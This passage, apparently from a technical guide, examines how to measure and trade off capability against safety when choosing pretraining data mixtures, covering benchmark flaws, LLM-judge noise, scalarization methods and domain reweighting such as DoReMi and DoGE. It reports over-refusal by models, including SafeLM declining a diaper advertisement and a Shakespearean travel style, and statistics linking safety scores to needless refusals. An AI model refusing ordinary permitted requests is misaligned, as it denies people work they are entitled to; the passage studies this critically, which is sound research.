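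A safety score can be useful even if it has a high positive correlation with capability. If capability makes models safer in some respect, a frontier of one point is the correct answer. The danger is that the score measures knowledge when the developer cares about behaviour. A model can recognise the right thing to do and still not do it. On MACHIAVELLI, which scores how agents behave in text adventure games, safety had a correlation of −0.50 with capability, compared with +0.82 on ETHICS.

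The correlations in *Safetywashing* may also be higher than those a developer would find among proxy runs. Its models ranged from half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters, while proxy runs usually share one size and token budget. For example, Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which grades a model's stated probabilities, may isolate calibration when techniques are compared on a single model, but mostly reflects accuracy across different models, with a correlation of 0.96. It therefore makes sense to repeat the check on the first batch of proxy runs.

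Another problem is that a weak model may do little harm only because it is incompetent. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so, as Wang and colleagues note, a failed attempt counts as safe. Among 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, but was near the bottom on a test of graduate-level science. The score doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts, but AgentHarm records refusals separately, so a developer can check how often the model refused.

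Safety classifiers can also label incoherent output unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ARC, whose science questions have single-letter answers, and some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although they contained nothing harmful. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%, and much of that rise was probably an artefact of this mislabelling. Accuracy on ARC rose from 78% to 87%, so the capability score did not reveal the problem.

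Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of a model's replies alongside its safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model (they used GPT-2) and tends to be high for gibberish. Repetitive nonsense can have low perplexity, so reading a sample of replies is also worthwhile, especially for small proxy models.

### Trivial policies and over-refusal

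A model that treats every request alike shouldn't get a good safety score. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, shows how easily this can happen. The model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a model always answers "unsafe", its recall is 1 and its precision is π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score is then

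F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Here π is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe records and on unsafe ones, avoids this problem because the constant answer scores only 0.5.

The harmful-response rate has an even worse version of this flaw. A model that refuses every request scores zero, the best possible result. Multiple-choice capability tests may not reveal the refusals, because evaluators often score them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, without asking it to write a reply. This model could then appear on the frontier, or even dominate useful ones.

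The remedy is to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. XSTest, a common benchmark for this, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports refusal rates for the two sets separately. One of its fine-tuned models refused 76% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones.

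Over-refusal often rises as harmful responses fall. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of borderline but harmless requests.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows the same tension when only the data changes. It compares two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, one trained on harmful prompts alone and the other on the same prompts plus an equal number of harmless ones written to look like attacks. Adding the harmless prompts raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 2–3% to 5–8%, depending on how the researchers chose the harmful prompts, but cut refusals of ordinary harmless requests from 32–36% to 14–17%. Without over-refusal as an objective, adding the harmless prompts would appear only to make the model worse.

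Pretraining data can cause the same problem. In Lu and colleagues' work, the copy trained on safety text refused more requests of both kinds. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes two odd refusals by SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*. It declined to design a diaper advertisement because the product was for children, and it rejected a Shakespearean style as inappropriate for a trip to Japan. These two examples don't show how often such refusals occur. Sam and colleagues measured compliance with ordinary requests and found that starting safety interventions earlier in pretraining slightly improved it under normal sampling. With SafeBeam, a method of generating text that steers away from harmful continuations, the earlier interventions slightly increased over-refusal.

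Over-refusal needs a separate measure. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a harmfulness classifier correctly labels the refusal of a harmless request as safe, so it misses the error. Searching replies for stock refusal phrases agrees well with human judgement on XSTest but is less reliable for base models, which don't refuse in the usual phrases. A classifier trained or prompted to recognise refusals can also catch polite explanations and redirections.

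The choice of over-refusal benchmark matters too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused far more on XSTest than on OR-Bench, which concentrates on ambiguous requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages the two benchmarks. Averaging gives broader coverage, but the developer should also check the two scores separately in case they move in opposite directions.

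Keeping over-refusal as a separate objective makes the hard tradeoff between harmful answers and needless refusals visible. A tutoring service and a general chatbot may accept very different numbers of needless refusals to prevent one harmful answer, but a safety score that already includes over-refusal uses the same fixed tradeoff for both.

### Noise from judges and small samples

Many harmful-response rates come from a language model acting as judge, and the wording of its instructions can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same replies from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Superficial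 rewording caused most of the variation, even when the method of judging stayed the same.

Using one judge and one wording for every run removes only part of this problem. A shift that affects all runs equally leaves dominance unchanged, but the shifts were far from equal. Zhang compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.89 across six models, which make 15 pairs, so two wordings disagreed about just under one pair on average.

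The reversals happened among models with similar harmful-response rates. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording in 84% of the samples. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places. Neighbouring mixtures on a frontier are likely to have similar rates, so the wording could determine which of them looks dominated.

Much of the sensitivity came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points between wordings, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. A developer who doesn't count copyright as part of safety could drop those requests and get a much steadier score. For the rest, it would help to label a few hundred replies by hand and use the wording that best matches the labels. Zhang had no human labels, so couldn't determine which wording was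 most accurate.

Over-refusal seems easier to judge than harmful compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports a correlation of 0.990 between different evaluators' over-refusal scores, but only 0.356 between their harmful-compliance scores on borderline replies. This is another reason to keep the two scores separate, because combining them would add the noise in the harmful-compliance score to the over-refusal score.

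Published benchmarks rarely help with estimating noise. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly on pass-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals, so developers have to make their own estimates. The most useful estimate comes from training several models on the same mixture, each with a different seed, and comparing the spread of their safety scores with the spread between mixtures. If the two spreads are about equal, more test prompts may not help, because the variation may come from the models themselves.

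A small set of models can also suggest a trade-off that isn't there. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and specificity on R-Judge, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe. Models that avoided harmful tasks seemed to raise more false alarms. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about as many as would be expected if the two scores were unrelated.

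A frontier is even easier to misread, because it slopes by definition. If both scores of seven runs were pure noise, about 2.6 runs would be undominated on average, and they would look like a trade-off. The slope is therefore weak evidence of a real trade-off until new runs reproduce it.

The correlation of 0.836 in *SSP-Bench* can't show that changing the mixture would cause more over-refusal, because it comes from models that differ in size and post-training as well as in data. Comparing unrelated models can also hide a trade-off that each developer faces when dividing up a token budget, since developers with more resources may do better on both capability and safety. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* provides more direct evidence because it changed only the training data, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The equivalent for pretraining is a series of runs that differ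 only in their mixture weights, with repeat seeds at least at the two ends of the series.

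## Combining objectives into one score

Even with sound measurements, a developer usually has at least two objectives, and different mixtures score best on each. Scalarization combines the objectives into a single number, so the developer can pick the mixture with the lowest score. Some scalarization methods can never pick certain mixtures on the frontier.

### Three scores for the same five runs

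Let f₁ be capability error and f₂ the harmful-response rate. The score weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each objective counts. Like mixture weights, they are non-negative and sum to one, but they do not represent amounts of training data.

The simplest score is the weighted sum:

λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂

With equal weights, B has the lowest sum of the five invented runs, at 0.38, followed by E at 0.40, C at 0.42, A at 0.45 and D at 0.50. If both weights are positive, no other run can dominate the one with the lowest weighted sum, because a dominating run would have a lower sum. *Decision Methods and Models*, a set of university lecture notes, gives this proof and points out that it fails when a weight is zero. With no weight on harmful responses, two runs with the same capability error tie, even if one is far more harmful.

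The Chebyshev score looks only at the worst weighted shortfall. It measures each objective from an ideal point (z₁, z₂), which combines the best value of each objective even though no single run achieves both:

max(λ₁(f₁ − z₁), λ₂(f₂ − z₂))

In the example, A has the lowest capability error and E the lowest harmful-response rate, so the ideal point is (0.30, 0.20). C is 0.20 and 0.14 away from that point. With weights of 0.4 on capability error and 0.6 on harmful responses, its weighted shortfalls are 0.080 and 0.084, and its score is the larger one, 0.084. B and E both score 0.12, D scores 0.15 and A scores 0.24, so C has the lowest score and is the best choice under these weights.

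The third method, often called the epsilon-constraint method, minimizes one objective under a limit on the other:

minimize f₁ subject to f₂ ≤ ε

If ε is 0.35, only C and E qualify, and C has the lower capability error.

The table shows which settings select each run:

| Run | Weighted sum: weight on capability error | Chebyshev: weight on capability error | Limit on harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
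| A | Above 0.77 | Above 0.87 | 0.60 or higher |
| B | 0.45 to 0.77 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 0.40 to just under 0.60 |
| C | None | 0.32 to 0.50 | 0.34 to just under 0.40 |
| D | None | None | None |
| E | Below 0.45 | Below 0.32 | 0.20 to just under 0.34 |

All three methods reject D, as they should, since B and C dominate it. Only the weighted sum also rejects C.

The other two scores also have weaknesses. The Chebyshev score depends only on the largest shortfall, so a run with C's harmful-response rate and a capability error of 0.45 would tie with C at 0.084, even though it dominates C. Adding a small multiple of the weighted sum breaks such ties. A hard limit is sensitive to noise near the boundary. If C's true harmful-response rate is 0.34, a test with 500 prompts will put it above 0.35 about three times in ten, and the developer would then choose E and lose 10 points of capability.

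### Why no weighted sum selects C

With capability error on the horizontal axis and harmful-response rate on the vertical axis, the straight line from run B to run E passes through the point P = (0.50, 0.283). P has the same capability error as run C but a lower harmful-response rate, so C lies above the line.

P is an average of B and E, with weights 5/12 and 7/12. A weighted sum of the objectives is linear, so its value at P is the same average of its values at B and E. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so at least one of B and E has a sum no higher than P's. If harmful responses have any weight, C's sum is higher than P's, so it is also higher than the sum for B or E. If they have no weight, A and B both score better than C because their capability error is lower.

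With any number of objectives, a weighted sum cannot select a result if some average of other achievable results dominates it. The results it can select lie where a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) can touch the set of achievable results from below. A weighted sum can reach every point on a convex frontier, meaning one with no dents.

Moving from B to C adds 14 points of capability error and removes 6 points of harmful responses, or 2.3 points of error for each point of harm removed. Moving from C to E adds only 0.7 points of error for each point of harm removed. A weighted sum gives a point of harm the same weight everywhere, so a developer who accepts the first trade should also accept the second. C makes sense only for a developer whose valuation changes along the way, for example because a rule forbids harmful-response rates above 35% or because a capability error above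 50% would make the product useless.

A Chebyshev score can select results in the dent because all outcomes with the same score lie on two sides of a rectangle, which shrinks towards the ideal point as the score falls. A particular frontier result gets the lowest score if each objective's weight is inversely proportional to the result's distance from the ideal point on that objective. The corner of the rectangle then falls on the result, and any outcome with a lower score would have to be better on both objectives, which is impossible because the result is on the frontier. For C, the distances of 0.20 and 0.14 give weights of about 0.41 and 0.59, close to those used above. The ideal point has to be slightly better than the best observed values for this to work at the ends of the frontier, where one of the distances would otherwise be zero.

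*In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) credits the general result to Choo and Atkins in 1983, and notes that the weights needed for a given point are unknown in advance. So even though every point can be reached, a developer doesn't know which weights to try.

### Units and spacing

The effect of a weight in a combined score depends on the scale of the objective it multiplies. In the steering experiments by Li and colleagues, loss ranged from 2.60 to 3.23 while ToxiGen toxicity ranged from about 3 to 50. An equally weighted sum would depend almost entirely on toxicity and pick the strongly steered 4chan model, which had by far the worst loss. Phan makes a similar complaint about averaging over domains, where perplexity can range from about 4 to 44. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so those values correspond to losses of about 1.4 and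 3.8, and hard domains count for more in an average of perplexities than in an average of losses.

A common remedy is to rescale each objective so that its best observed value becomes 0 and its worst becomes 1. This doesn't help C, because rescaling only amounts to a different choice of weights. It also makes the result depend on which runs are in the set. After rescaling, equal weights select B from the five runs. Adding a sixth run with a capability error of 0.90 and a harmful-response rate of 0.15 stretches the capability scale more than the safety scale. Equal weights then select E, even though B and E are unchanged and the new run is useless. It is better to fix the scale before the search, for instance by using the current model's scores and the worst acceptable values.

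Even with sensible units, a developer can't map the frontier evenly by trying evenly spaced weights, as Das and Dennis showed in 1997. In the example, the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 select E five times, B three times and A three times. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, describe the problem as one of speed. As the weight changes steadily, the selected point races along some stretches of the frontier and barely moves along others. If s(λ) is the distance travelled along the frontier by the time the weight reaches λ, the fraction covered is

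Φ(λ) = s(λ) / s(1)

Choosing the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1 gives N + 1 evenly spaced points. Φ is rarely known beforehand, so SURF solves the problem for a few weights, estimates Φ from the distances between neighbouring results, chooses new weights and repeats. Jiang and colleagues found that SURF covered the frontier more evenly than the alternatives they tried on bandit problems, simulated control tasks and language-model alignment.

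For data mixtures, each new weight could require many new training runs, so the method is practical mainly when a response surface can predict the outcomes. Distance along the frontier also depends on the units. No choice of weights will select a result inside a dent in the frontier. If the selected result still jumps from B to E however finely the developer divides the weights, either there is a dent between them or the developer hasn't yet tried the right mixtures. The developer can find out which by setting a limit inside the gap, such as a harmful-response rate of at most 0.35.

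### A weighted sum inside another

Any model trained on a data mixture already comes from a weighted sum, before anyone combines its evaluation scores. If a fraction wᵢ of the training tokens comes from domain i, and Lᵢ(θ) is the average loss on that domain of a model with parameters θ, then the expected training loss is

w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ)

The training objective for a mixture of 80% web text, 15% mathematics and 5% safety text is thus 0.80 times the web loss plus 0.15 times the mathematics loss plus 0.05 times the safety-text loss. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) weights the tasks of translation models this way, by sampling more sentence pairs from one language than from another.

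Choosing the mixture is a separate, outer problem. Let θ(w) be the model that results from training on mixture w. The developer evaluates it and looks for the mixture that minimizes, say,

λ₁f₁(θ(w)) + λ₂f₂(θ(w))

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, set out this two-level structure with a single evaluation loss on the outside. That loss is often itself a combination. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, compare five methods that fit functions to proxy runs, and four of them choose the mixture by a plain or weighted average of validation losses. (DoReMi, a method that reweights domains during a proxy run, targets the worst domain instead.)

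At the inner level, if every domain loss is a convex function of the parameters, sweeping through all the mixtures and training to the optimum each time would trace the whole frontier of domain losses. Convexity here means that averaging two models' parameters gives a model whose loss is no higher than the average of their losses. So for any two achievable sets of domain losses, some model does at least as well as their midpoint on every domain. The frontier therefore can't have dents, and each point on it minimizes the weighted sum of domain losses for some choice of mixture weights.

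This guarantee covers the training losses and nothing else. A harmful-response rate is a property of the trained model that training never tried to minimize, so it can vary with the mixture in any way at all. Here is an invented case in which the inner level works perfectly. A model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Its loss on web text is θ² and its loss on safety text is (1 − θ)², both convex. If the safety share is w, training gives θ = w, and sweeping the share from 0 to 1 produces every point on the frontier of the two losses. Now suppose the evaluations come out as

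capability error = 0.3 + 0.3θ

harmful-response rate = 0.6 − 0.4θ²

More safety text always raises the first score and lowers the second, so no mixture dominates any other. But adding safety text reduces harmful responses only slightly at first and much more as its share nears 100%, which makes the frontier bulge away from the origin. A 50% share gives (0.45, 0.50), while the midpoint between the two ends is (0.45, 0.40). Any weighted sum of the two evaluations therefore selects either no safety text or only safety text. Phan tested existing data-mixing methods on ZDT-2, a standard test problem with a frontier of the same shape, and found that they favoured the easier of its two objectives.

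A trade-off in training loss (the inner level) may also disappear in test loss (the outer level). When Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into both French and Romanian, they found a clear frontier in training loss, because training more on one language worsened the fit to the other. In test loss there was no frontier, and a mixture of roughly 30% and 70% was best for both languages. This was probably because the Romanian data was scarce (about 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French) and the models overfitted it when it was repeated too often.

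### Whether weighted sums fall short in practice

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network to do several tasks, have debated for years whether the inner weighted sum is good enough. Many have proposed optimizers that compute a separate gradient for each task (the direction of parameter change that raises that task's loss fastest) and combine the gradients so that improving one task harms the others less. One of the best known, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), searches for a step that lowers every task's loss at once.

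Two papers from 2022 found little benefit from specialized multi-task optimizers. In one of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues minimized the plain sum of the losses and added standard remedies for overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout. No specialized optimizer consistently beat this approach on image recognition or reinforcement learning. They suggest that the specialized optimizers had seemed better because these methods also reduce overfitting.

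Xin and colleagues compared whole frontiers, training 54 models for each pair of languages to cover nine sampling ratios and six learning rates, alongside models trained with the specialized optimizers. In training loss, the specialized optimizers only reached points on the frontier that varying the sampling ratio had already found. These optimizers also cut training speed by more than half, and spending the same compute on a deeper network improved performance on both languages.

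The two papers differ on how much the weights matter. Kurin and colleagues got good results with equal weights. On a street-scene dataset, Xin and colleagues found that one task's loss was about ten times larger than the other's, and most of the frontier came from models that gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. They also found that results varied six to seven times as much across a sparse search over learning rates as across seeds. If proxy runs are badly tuned, the learning rate could therefore determine which mixture looks dominated.

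In response, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that weighted sums can miss part of the frontier even in very simple networks. They studied two-layer linear networks in which the tasks share a hidden layer with fewer units than there are tasks, so the tasks compete for capacity. The achievable results then form several curved surfaces. Two surfaces can meet in a valley, and a balanced result at the bottom may be on the frontier even though no weighted sum can reach it. In an experiment on predicting the torques of three robot arms, they trained 100,000 models with random task weights. The results clustered where the model did well on only one or two tasks, while MGDA found balanced results that the weighted sums had missed.

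The proof covers two cases, the narrowest possible hidden layer and one that is one unit short of the number of tasks. In the narrowest case, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. This quickly becomes less likely as tasks are added, but with two tasks it is always possible, because flipping one sign is enough. Xin and colleagues plotted only two-task frontiers, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. This is only a partial explanation, because Xin and colleagues' networks weren't linear. Hu and colleagues argued that the convex theory behind the earlier experiments doesn't apply to modern networks, so nobody had explained why weighted sums worked so well. They weren't trying to refute the experiments themselves.

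Later work hasn't settled the matter. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that weighted sums miss dented parts of the frontier in theory but match other optimizers in practice, and treats finding good weights efficiently as the main open problem. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a method that makes no convexity assumption, using both to reduce bias in predictions from census data. The two frontiers looked similar, though the second method needed fewer trials to cover its frontier. Jiang and colleagues offer one reason dents might be rare. Some problems are not convex in the model's parameters but become convex after a one-to-one change of variables, and weighted sums can then reach the whole frontier. Under certain assumptions, they show this for a form of reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for straying from its starting behaviour, but nobody has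 shown it for a harmful-response rate as a function of pretraining data.

The evidence gives little reason to abandon ordinary data mixing at the inner level, although it comes from models far smaller than today's language models and mostly from two tasks at a time. But the success of weighted sums there doesn't justify using one at the outer level. The main practical argument for weighted sums is that the alternatives need per-task gradients, which take a lot of compute. That argument doesn't apply when a developer is comparing finished runs, because computing a Chebyshev score or applying a limit to a table of results takes almost no compute.

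Hu and colleagues also describe a way to remove the dents in the frontier by answering each query with one of two models chosen at random. The expected loss and error rates are then weighted averages of the two models' values. Sending 5/12 of requests to B and 7/12 to E would give a capability error of 0.50 and a harmful-response rate of 0.283, which dominates C. If this is allowed, a weighted sum loses nothing by skipping C. However, the developer would have to train and serve two large models, and users would get inconsistent answers. Random selection is also a poor safeguard against misuse, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking until B replies.

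### When one score is enough

A single score is enough if the developer knows, before seeing the results, how much capability they would give up for a given reduction in harm, and would accept that trade-off anywhere on the frontier. It is also enough if one run dominates all the others, since any weighted sum with positive weights will select it. If the developer has a firm requirement instead, a limit expresses it more directly than a weight, and limits extend easily to more objectives. For example, one could minimize capability error subject to a harmful-response rate of at most 35% and an over-refusal rate of at most 10%. The developer also finds out if no mixture tried so far meets the limits.

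Developers often have neither a price nor a requirement, so they pick round numbers as weights. In the example, raising the weight on capability error from 0.45 to 0.46 switches the selection from E to B and doubles the harmful-response rate from 20% to 40%, though nobody could justify choosing one weight over the other. At 0.45, E scores 0.380 and B scores 0.382, so anyone who saw only the scores would think the two runs interchangeable.

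Recording every objective separately for every run is therefore worthwhile, even if the final choice is based on a combined score. People who struggle to state a weight can often say whether they would accept 24 more points of capability error to halve the harmful-response rate, and their answer narrows down the weights. The score can be changed after the runs are finished without further training, but its effects are harder to undo if it was used to choose which mixtures to train, because a search guided only by weighted sums may never train a mixture on the part of the frontier where C lies.

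## Reweighting domains during a proxy run

Testing every candidate mixture with its own proxy run soon takes too much compute as the number of candidates grows. Domain reweighting methods train a single proxy model and adjust the weights during the run, raising them for domains that seem to need it. These methods optimize training losses, which are the inner level of the problem. A run normally produces one mixture, which can be a useful candidate but is at best one point on a frontier.

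### How DoReMi works

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced the best-known of these methods. It has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an ordinary mixture, such as the corpus's default. Its loss on each domain shows roughly what a model of that size can achieve there.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size. The batches sample all domains equally, but a weight αᵢ multiplies the loss on domain i and so controls its influence. After each batch, raise the weights of the domains where the proxy lags furthest behind the reference model.
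3. Average the weights over the whole proxy run.
4. Train the large model in the usual way, using the averages as its mixture weights.

The lag in step 2 is the excess loss, eᵢ. For each token, it is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, or zero if the proxy does better. The average over the batch's tokens from domain i gives eᵢ. The weights then change by a rule called exponentiated gradient:

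new αᵢ = αᵢ exp(ηeᵢ) / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(ηeⱼ)

The step size η is 1. Finally, DoReMi blends in 0.1% of a uniform mixture, so that no weight reaches zero. Here is one update with invented numbers:

| Domain | Weight before | Excess loss | Weight × exp(excess) | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.5526 | 0.444 |
| Mathematics | 0.300 | 0.40 | 0.4475 | 0.360 |
| Safety text | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.2443 | 0.196 |

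The products sum to 1.2444. Dividing each product by that sum and then blending gives the last column. Safety text has twice the excess loss of web text, but its weight still falls slightly because mathematics has a much larger excess loss. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten updates, mathematics would hold about 85% of the weight. In a real run, the proxy would start to catch up on mathematics, and weight would shift to other domains. These swings are one reason to average the weights over the run.

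Using the excess loss avoids giving text more weight just because it is hard to predict. A domain of random serial numbers would always have a high loss, but the reference model's loss on it would be just as high. Xie and colleagues also tried using only the proxy's loss, which favours hard domains, and only the reference model's loss with its sign reversed, which favours easy ones. Both gave lower downstream accuracy than the excess loss, which is the difference between the two models' losses.

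### The original results

The main experiment in 2023 used the Pile, a public corpus with 22 domains. Xie and colleagues found the weights with 280-million-parameter models and then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the resulting mixture. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's default mixture. It also took only 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that the default-mixture model reached after 200,000. The two small runs used 8% as much compute as the large one.

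DoReMi raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of general web text, from 11% to 61%, and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model trained on this mixture had a lower loss than one trained on the default mixture on all 22 domains, even those whose share had shrunk. The new mixture therefore dominated the default, which can't have been on the Pareto frontier for domain losses. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that text in between helps with the other domains.

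The gains were smaller on GLaM, a corpus with eight domains. The first DoReMi mixture did about as well as a uniform one. A second round used a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, and the resulting mixture did as well as one that Google had tuned on downstream tasks.

A larger proxy didn't necessarily produce a better mixture. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the average loss across domains was 1.64 with the default mixture, 1.54 with weights from a one-billion-parameter proxy, and 1.40 with weights from a 280-million-parameter proxy. The larger proxy also gave more weight to a different collection of web text, OpenWebText2. Xie and colleagues suspect that the optimizer works less well on larger models.

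### A Chebyshev score over domain losses

If rᵢ is the reference model's loss on domain i, DoReMi's proxy run tries to solve

minimize over θ: max over α of Σᵢ αᵢ(Lᵢ(θ) − rᵢ)

For any given model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the domain with the largest excess loss. The problem is therefore the same as minimizing

maxᵢ (Lᵢ(θ) − rᵢ)

This is a Chebyshev score with equal score weights and the reference losses in place of the ideal point. Unlike the ideal point, the reference losses come from a real model, so the proxy can beat them. The algorithm only approximates this score because it sets negative token differences to zero.

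In principle, a Chebyshev score can select results inside a dent in the frontier. But DoReMi discards the proxy model and keeps only the averaged weights, and training on a fixed mixture minimizes a weighted sum. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the optimizer that DoReMi adapts, shows when this difference matters. If the losses are convex, the model with the lowest worst-case loss also minimizes the weighted sum for some fixed set of weights. If they aren't, there may be no such weights. In the paper's counterexample, with two data points and one parameter, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

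The proof that the optimizer converges also assumes convex losses, which language models don't have. So there is no guarantee that DoReMi's proxy run solves its optimization problem, or that retraining would reproduce the solution if it did.

Retraining can give a better model than the proxy. Xie and colleagues' one-billion-parameter proxy had a higher loss in all 22 domains than a model trained on the default mixture. A fresh model of the same size, trained with the proxy's averaged domain weights, beat the default in 19 of them. They think the gap arises because the proxy is trained by reweighting each domain's loss, while the final model is trained by changing how much data is sampled from each domain. The proxy can't have found a good worst-case solution here, but its domain weights were still useful. DoReMi is probably best treated as a heuristic for proposing a mixture, which still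 needs testing.

### Obtaining more than one mixture

DoReMi returns one mixture because each run has one set of reference losses and treats all excess losses as equally important. A developer could get more mixtures by running it again with different reference losses. For example, if the reference loss on safety text were lowered by 0.2, the proxy would have to beat the reference model by 0.2 there to bring its excess loss to zero. In the worked update, this would raise the excess loss on safety text from 0.20 to as much as 0.40, and the domain's weight would rise to 0.230 instead of falling to 0.196.

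Training the reference model on a different mixture would change all the targets at once. Xie and colleagues did this in their second round on GLaM, but they were trying to improve a single mixture. They also suggest specialized reference models for particular applications. Each new set of targets needs another proxy run, so ten mixtures would require ten proxy runs plus any new reference runs.

Even then, the results would trace a frontier of domain losses, which is a poor guide to harmful responses. A refusal or toxicity score can't simply replace a loss, because DoReMi compares losses at every step and trains the proxy on their gradients. A small base model rarely refuses anything, and measuring its refusal rate means generating and judging complete replies, which would be far too slow to do 200,000 times. The refusal rate also provides no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the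 parameters usually leaves the number of refusals the same.

The developer would have to express the behaviour as a loss, such as the average loss on well-written refusals of harmful requests. A second loss, on helpful answers to harmless requests, would guard against over-refusal. These losses may still predict behaviour poorly, so it is worth checking whether the loss and the refusal rate rank a few existing models in the same order.

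### Average losses and separate targets

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, proposed a method that needs no reference model and can aim at text outside the training mixture. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on training domain j, and G the sum of the gradients of the target losses. DoGE multiplies each domain's weight by

exp(η gⱼ · G / μ)

and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here η is the proxy's learning rate and μ controls how fast the weights can change. The product gⱼ · G is large when a training step on domain j would also lower the target losses. As in DoReMi, the weights averaged over the proxy run become the mixture for the large model.

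If the targets are the training domains, DoGE tries to minimize their average loss, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. But the target can also be something the model doesn't train on. When Fan and colleagues made Catalan the target and trained on five larger languages, DoGE gave more weight to those related to Catalan. A developer could also use the loss on safe replies as one target and the loss on mathematics or general text as another. Repeating the proxy run with different weights on the two targets would give several mixtures, though none from a non-convex part of the frontier.

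Fan and colleagues compared the methods on SlimPajama, a corpus with seven domains, using 684-million-parameter final models:

| Mixture | Average perplexity | Perplexity on the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.53 | 49.07 |
| DoReMi, 10,000 proxy steps | 17.17 | 56.12 |
| DoReMi, 50,000 proxy steps | 16.12 | 42.56 |
| DoGE, 10,000 proxy steps | 15.81 | 44.57 |

DoGE had the best average, and the longer DoReMi run did best on the worst domain, which roughly matches what each method aims for. The shorter DoReMi run was worse than uniform sampling on both measures. Running DoReMi for longer also changed each domain's share of the mixture by an average of 8 percentage points, which is large given that the average share in a seven-domain mixture is 14%.

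The average loss over the target tasks can fall even when one task makes no progress. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) therefore weights the target tasks as well as the training domains. It measures how much each task's loss falls in a step, as a fraction of its current value. If one task's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.97 and another's from 1.50 to 1.49, the relative improvements are 1.0% and 0.7%, so the second task gains weight. GRAPE then raises the weights of training domains whose gradients would help the tasks with the most weight.

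GRAPE comes closer to what a safety developer needs because its targets are separate from the training domains and it prioritizes the target that is improving most slowly. In the main experiments, the targets were six reasoning benchmarks, represented by losses on their validation questions. GRAPE did better on them than uniform sampling and DoGE, with models of up to 0.7 billion parameters. Updating both the target weights and the domain weights every 100 steps added about 15% to the gradient computations.

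One weakness of GRAPE is that it would keep giving more weight to a task that improves slowly because the model has little left to learn or because no training domain helps with it. DoReMi's reference model, by contrast, offers some idea of what is achievable. GRAPE also adjusts the mixture during the main training run, so each run still produces one model. Its convergence proof assumes strongly convex losses, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation.

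### MGDA, IMTL and EPO

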